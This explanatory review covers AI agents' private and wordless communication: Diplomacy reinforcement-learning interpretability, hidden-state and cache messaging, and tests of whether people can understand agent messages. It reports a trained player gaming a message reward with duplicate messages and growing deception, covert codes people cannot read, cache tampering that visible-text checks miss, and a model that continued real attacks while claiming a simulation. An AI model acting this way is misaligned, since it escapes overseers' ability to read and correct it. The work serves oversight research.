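The models in both of these studies produced codes because they were asked to, so the studies show what models can do, not what they tend to do under training. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked at messages that changed during training. Their model, Qwen3-235B, played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate and fight over Europe. The successful run included 3,200 games and used no KL penalty. The paper describes training one model in games with other agents but doesn't report that the others also learned, so the study can't show whether players who learn together would develop a private code.

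To find out what had changed, the researchers ran the text of 900 games through a different model, Gemma 3, and analysed Gemma's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, as a much longer list, $z$, in which most entries are zero:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W x+b)$$

$W$ and $b$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder is trained to recover $x$ from $z$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$, called a feature, often responds to one recognisable thing, such as royal titles. This autoencoder had about 262,000 features. The researchers looked for features that became more or less active in the player's text as training went on, and a language model then described these features and grouped similar ones. Separately, other language models summarised the games and proposed changes of their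 own.

Most of the changes were in style and tactics. The player increasingly adopted an imperial persona, issued ultimatums, proposed formal pacts and wrote of its own "sphere of influence". Garbled text and messages in languages such as French and Italian also became more common. Late in training, the player began to send duplicate messages, because each message sent while the powers were planning their moves earned 0.02 points. Fifty messages earned as much as the basic reward for capturing a supply centre. The player also began to write duplicate entries in its private diary, although these earned nothing.

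Yan and colleagues then tested whether people could verify these findings. Three developers of the training environment rated the proposed changes and found those from the summaries most helpful. In a second study, 32 people read pairs of short excerpts and decided which came from later in training, first without a hint and then with a description of one change. Without hints they were right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Hints from grouped features helped for seven of 12 changes. Hints from summaries, which the developers had preferred, were the least useful for this task and helped for only one of six.

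The hints about foreign languages and garbled text made people less accurate, though these were the most obvious departures from readable English. One reason for the foreign-language result was that several of the excerpts contained no foreign language. A hint about growing deception also made people less accurate. The summaries described a player who proposed peace just before attacking, and an excerpt that contains only the proposal looks like an honest offer. There were only about 15 responses for each change, so the individual results are rough.

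### Messages without words

Some researchers let agents communicate without words. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and it uses the latest one to choose the next token. Choosing a token discards most of what the list contains, such as how close the model came to choosing something else. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 works, says a token can carry at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state can hold more than 40,000. It also points out that this capacity doesn't measure how much useful information a hidden state contains.

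Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, built a system called Interlat that passes hidden states between agents. It works like this:

1. The sender writes a plan for a simulated household task, and the program saves the hidden state behind each token.
2. The program puts these lists of numbers into the receiver's input, where the words of the plan would otherwise go.
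3. A small trained network, the adapter, converts them into a form the receiver can use.
4. The receiver chooses its actions.

The receiver needs training to make sense of the numbers, and it learns by lowering

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda_S\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}}+\lambda_A\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

The first term is lower when the receiver takes the right actions. The second is lower when hidden states from the current task and from another task lead to different predictions, which stops the receiver from ignoring the message. The third keeps the predictions close to those made from the same plan in English, so English still guides the training even though the messages contain no words. The weights $\lambda_S$ and $\lambda_A$ set how much the last two terms count.

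The table shows how often the receiver completed its task when it was a Qwen model with seven billion parameters.

| Message | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 62.2% | – |
| Plan in words | 64.3% | 62.4% | Not reported |
| Full-length hidden states | 70.5% | 65.4% | 9.19 s |
| Eight hidden states, after training to compress | 66.4% | 60.5% | 0.20 s |

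Full-length hidden states worked better than words, but on new tasks the compressed messages were no better than sending no message. A single agent trained on written plans completed 67.1% of familiar tasks and 64.9% of new ones, close to the best result in the table. On school competition maths, that kind of agent scored 38.4% overall against Interlat's 36.9%, though Interlat was slightly ahead on the hardest problems.

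Du and colleagues' headline 24-fold speed-up is relative to full-length hidden states. They measured it using eight hidden states, produced in 0.39 seconds without compression training. Liu mistakenly lists it as a gain over natural language.

*Learning to Communicate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses another kind of internal record, the key-value cache. This holds numbers a model has stored for every token it has processed, so that it can look back without reading the text again. In the paper's system, DiffMAS, each agent adds to a shared cache and the last one writes the answer. The researchers train the system on correct answers, for example to 210 maths problems. Their equations allow this training to adjust every agent's contribution, but their diagram shows updates only to weights added to the last agent. If the diagram is right, training mainly teaches the last agent to read the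 cache better.

With Qwen3-8B, the trained system solved 76.7% of the problems in a 2024 maths contest. A single agent and a group that exchanged text each solved 50.0%, and a group that shared caches without training solved 56.7%. The contest has only 30 problems, so the trained system solved eight more than the text group. On a test of common-sense science, the trained system scored 85.8% and the text group 84.2%. The text group had no extra training, so these gains can't be credited to sharing caches alone. The training also needed correct answers, so it still depended on labels rather than on a game between agents.

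### What the wordless channel costs

The clearest drawback is that people can't read the messages, which makes errors harder to trace. Liu also warns that numbers left over from an earlier session, or planted by an attacker, could affect an agent's later behaviour without leaving a record people can read. The survey cites an experiment in which checking only the visible text could miss tampering with the cache. A digital signature can show that nobody altered a message on the way, but a legitimate sender can still pass on something harmful.

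There are practical costs too. Many methods work only between copies of the same model, or need a trained converter between different ones. Caches are also large, so, as Liu explains, sending one saves time only if

$$\frac{S}{B}+h<T$$

Here $S$ is the size of the message, $B$ the speed of the connection and $T$ the time saved by skipping the text. The overhead $h$ is the time needed to set up the transfer, convert the numbers and insert them. Suppose skipping the text saves two seconds and the cache is 500 megabytes. Over a network that carries 100 megabytes a second, the transfer alone takes five seconds, so text is faster. Inside one machine, at 50,000 megabytes a second, the transfer takes a hundredth of a second. Studies use different models, hardware and definitions of delay, so their reported speed-ups can't be ranked.

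### Could training change the agents' concepts?

Pierucci and colleagues go further, arguing that models may use internal distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, and that training agents to cooperate could make such distinctions more likely. A reward for success and brevity encourages agents to drop any distinction their partners don't need. Training may also reorganise each agent's internal picture of the world around whatever helps the group coordinate.

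If warehouse robots learned to call a parcel "ready", the word might come to depend on a mixture of weight, destination, battery levels and the positions of the other robots. The messages would still be in English, but nobody could write a short definition of "ready".

Measurements support some parts of this argument. In the translation game, English drifted under a shared reward, and in the game with cartoon scenes, training the agents' image networks increased the gap between partners and people. The paper also cites an experiment by Ohmer and colleagues in which neural networks came to represent more strongly the attributes that their code distinguished, and partners' representations became more alike. But people could name those attributes. No experiment in the paper shows jointly trained language models developing a concept that people can't express, and the paper's examples of such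 concepts are hypothetical. Joint training isn't yet known to have this effect, but the possibility is a reason to look inside jointly trained agents.

### Is readable text worth keeping?

One reply to these worries is that the codes can be translated for people. In the flag game, giving other models the dictionary for GPT-4o's covert code raised the success of Alibaba's Qwen from 27% to 94% and Mistral's Pixtral from 12% to 88%. People weren't given the dictionary, so their low scores show that the code was unfamiliar, not that they couldn't learn it. A developer could require agents to file such a dictionary and log every message. This would work as long as the agents kept to the dictionary, but rewarding them for success doesn't require them to do so.

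Developers can also keep a readable log of some wordless messages. Interlat's full-length hidden states come from a plan that the sender writes in English, so a developer could store the plan with them. In the version that sends eight lists of numbers, the sender never produces any words, so there is no plan to store. Liu suggests sending a short readable statement with the numbers and binding the two cryptographically. The binding would show that they belong together, but someone would still have to test whether they mean the same thing.

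People use specialised language as well. Most readers could not follow a pilot's abbreviations or a page of algebra, and the conventions that regular partners form can puzzle a newcomer. This is acceptable because outsiders can learn the language and ask its users what they meant. A code used by agents would be no worse than jargon if people could learn it and its meanings stayed the same, but it would be much harder to supervise if it changed with every training run.

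The strongest reason to doubt the value of readable text is that it may not reveal why a model acted. Pierucci and colleagues describe an Anthropic investigation into cybersecurity tests that were meant to be simulated but were connected to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it wasn't. Making the evidence clearer did not reliably stop its attacks, and Anthropic warned against inferring what the model "believed" from what it had written. Still, the investigators could compare the model's reasoning with the evidence only because the reasoning was written down. A transcript can be a useful record of what a model wrote, the information it received and its next actions, even if it is a poor guide to the model's reasons.

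### Checking whether people would understand

A fluency score would flag BabelTele, since its perplexity is more than ten times that of ordinary text, but it would also flag a harmless page of abbreviations. It can't detect pragmatic drift, in which a trained partner and a person interpret the same message differently, because it is computed from the message alone. For example, "Order gloves as usual" gets the same score whether the partner orders one box or two.

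A useful check therefore has to involve human readers. The most direct one gives people the same message, background and choices as the partner agent, and compares their success. The flag experiment comes close to this, and GPT-4o's lead over people was 12 points with ordinary English, 28 with the compact code and 22 with the covert one. Because some of the gap was present even without a code, a developer should look for a gap that grows during training rather than any gap above zero.

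This costs some human labour, but less than rating every answer. If people succeed about 85% of the time, then with $n$ independent judgements the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{n}}$$

which comes to 2.5 percentage points for about 800 judgements. These people don't need to say which message they prefer. They only have to do what they think it asks.

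A model could stand in for people between these tests if it comes from a different family than the speaker and is good enough at the task. A model related to the speaker may understand messages that people can't. In the flag game, a copy of GPT-4o that made up its own code for the same pictures understood the speaker's covert code 71% of the time, without seeing the speaker's dictionary. A weak model may fail even when people could understand the messages. Pixtral found the right photograph from GPT-4o's covert descriptions only 11% of the time, but it managed no more than 17% when it played with a copy of itself in ordinary English, so its low score is weak evidence that the code was hard to read.

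Developers can also change the message and see whether the partner's performance changes. In the cartoon game, they could replace "Mike has a hat" with another true caption that people find equally helpful. If the partner's success drops and people's doesn't, the original caption probably carried a private meaning. Du and colleagues ran a similar test with hidden states. When they swapped in a message from a different task, success on familiar tasks fell from 70.5% to 61.4%, about the level without any message. The receiver was therefore using the message's content, but the test doesn't show what that content meant. In the hospital example, the manager could send "order gloves as usual" to a purchasing agent that had never worked with the agent that wrote the message, and count the boxes ordered.
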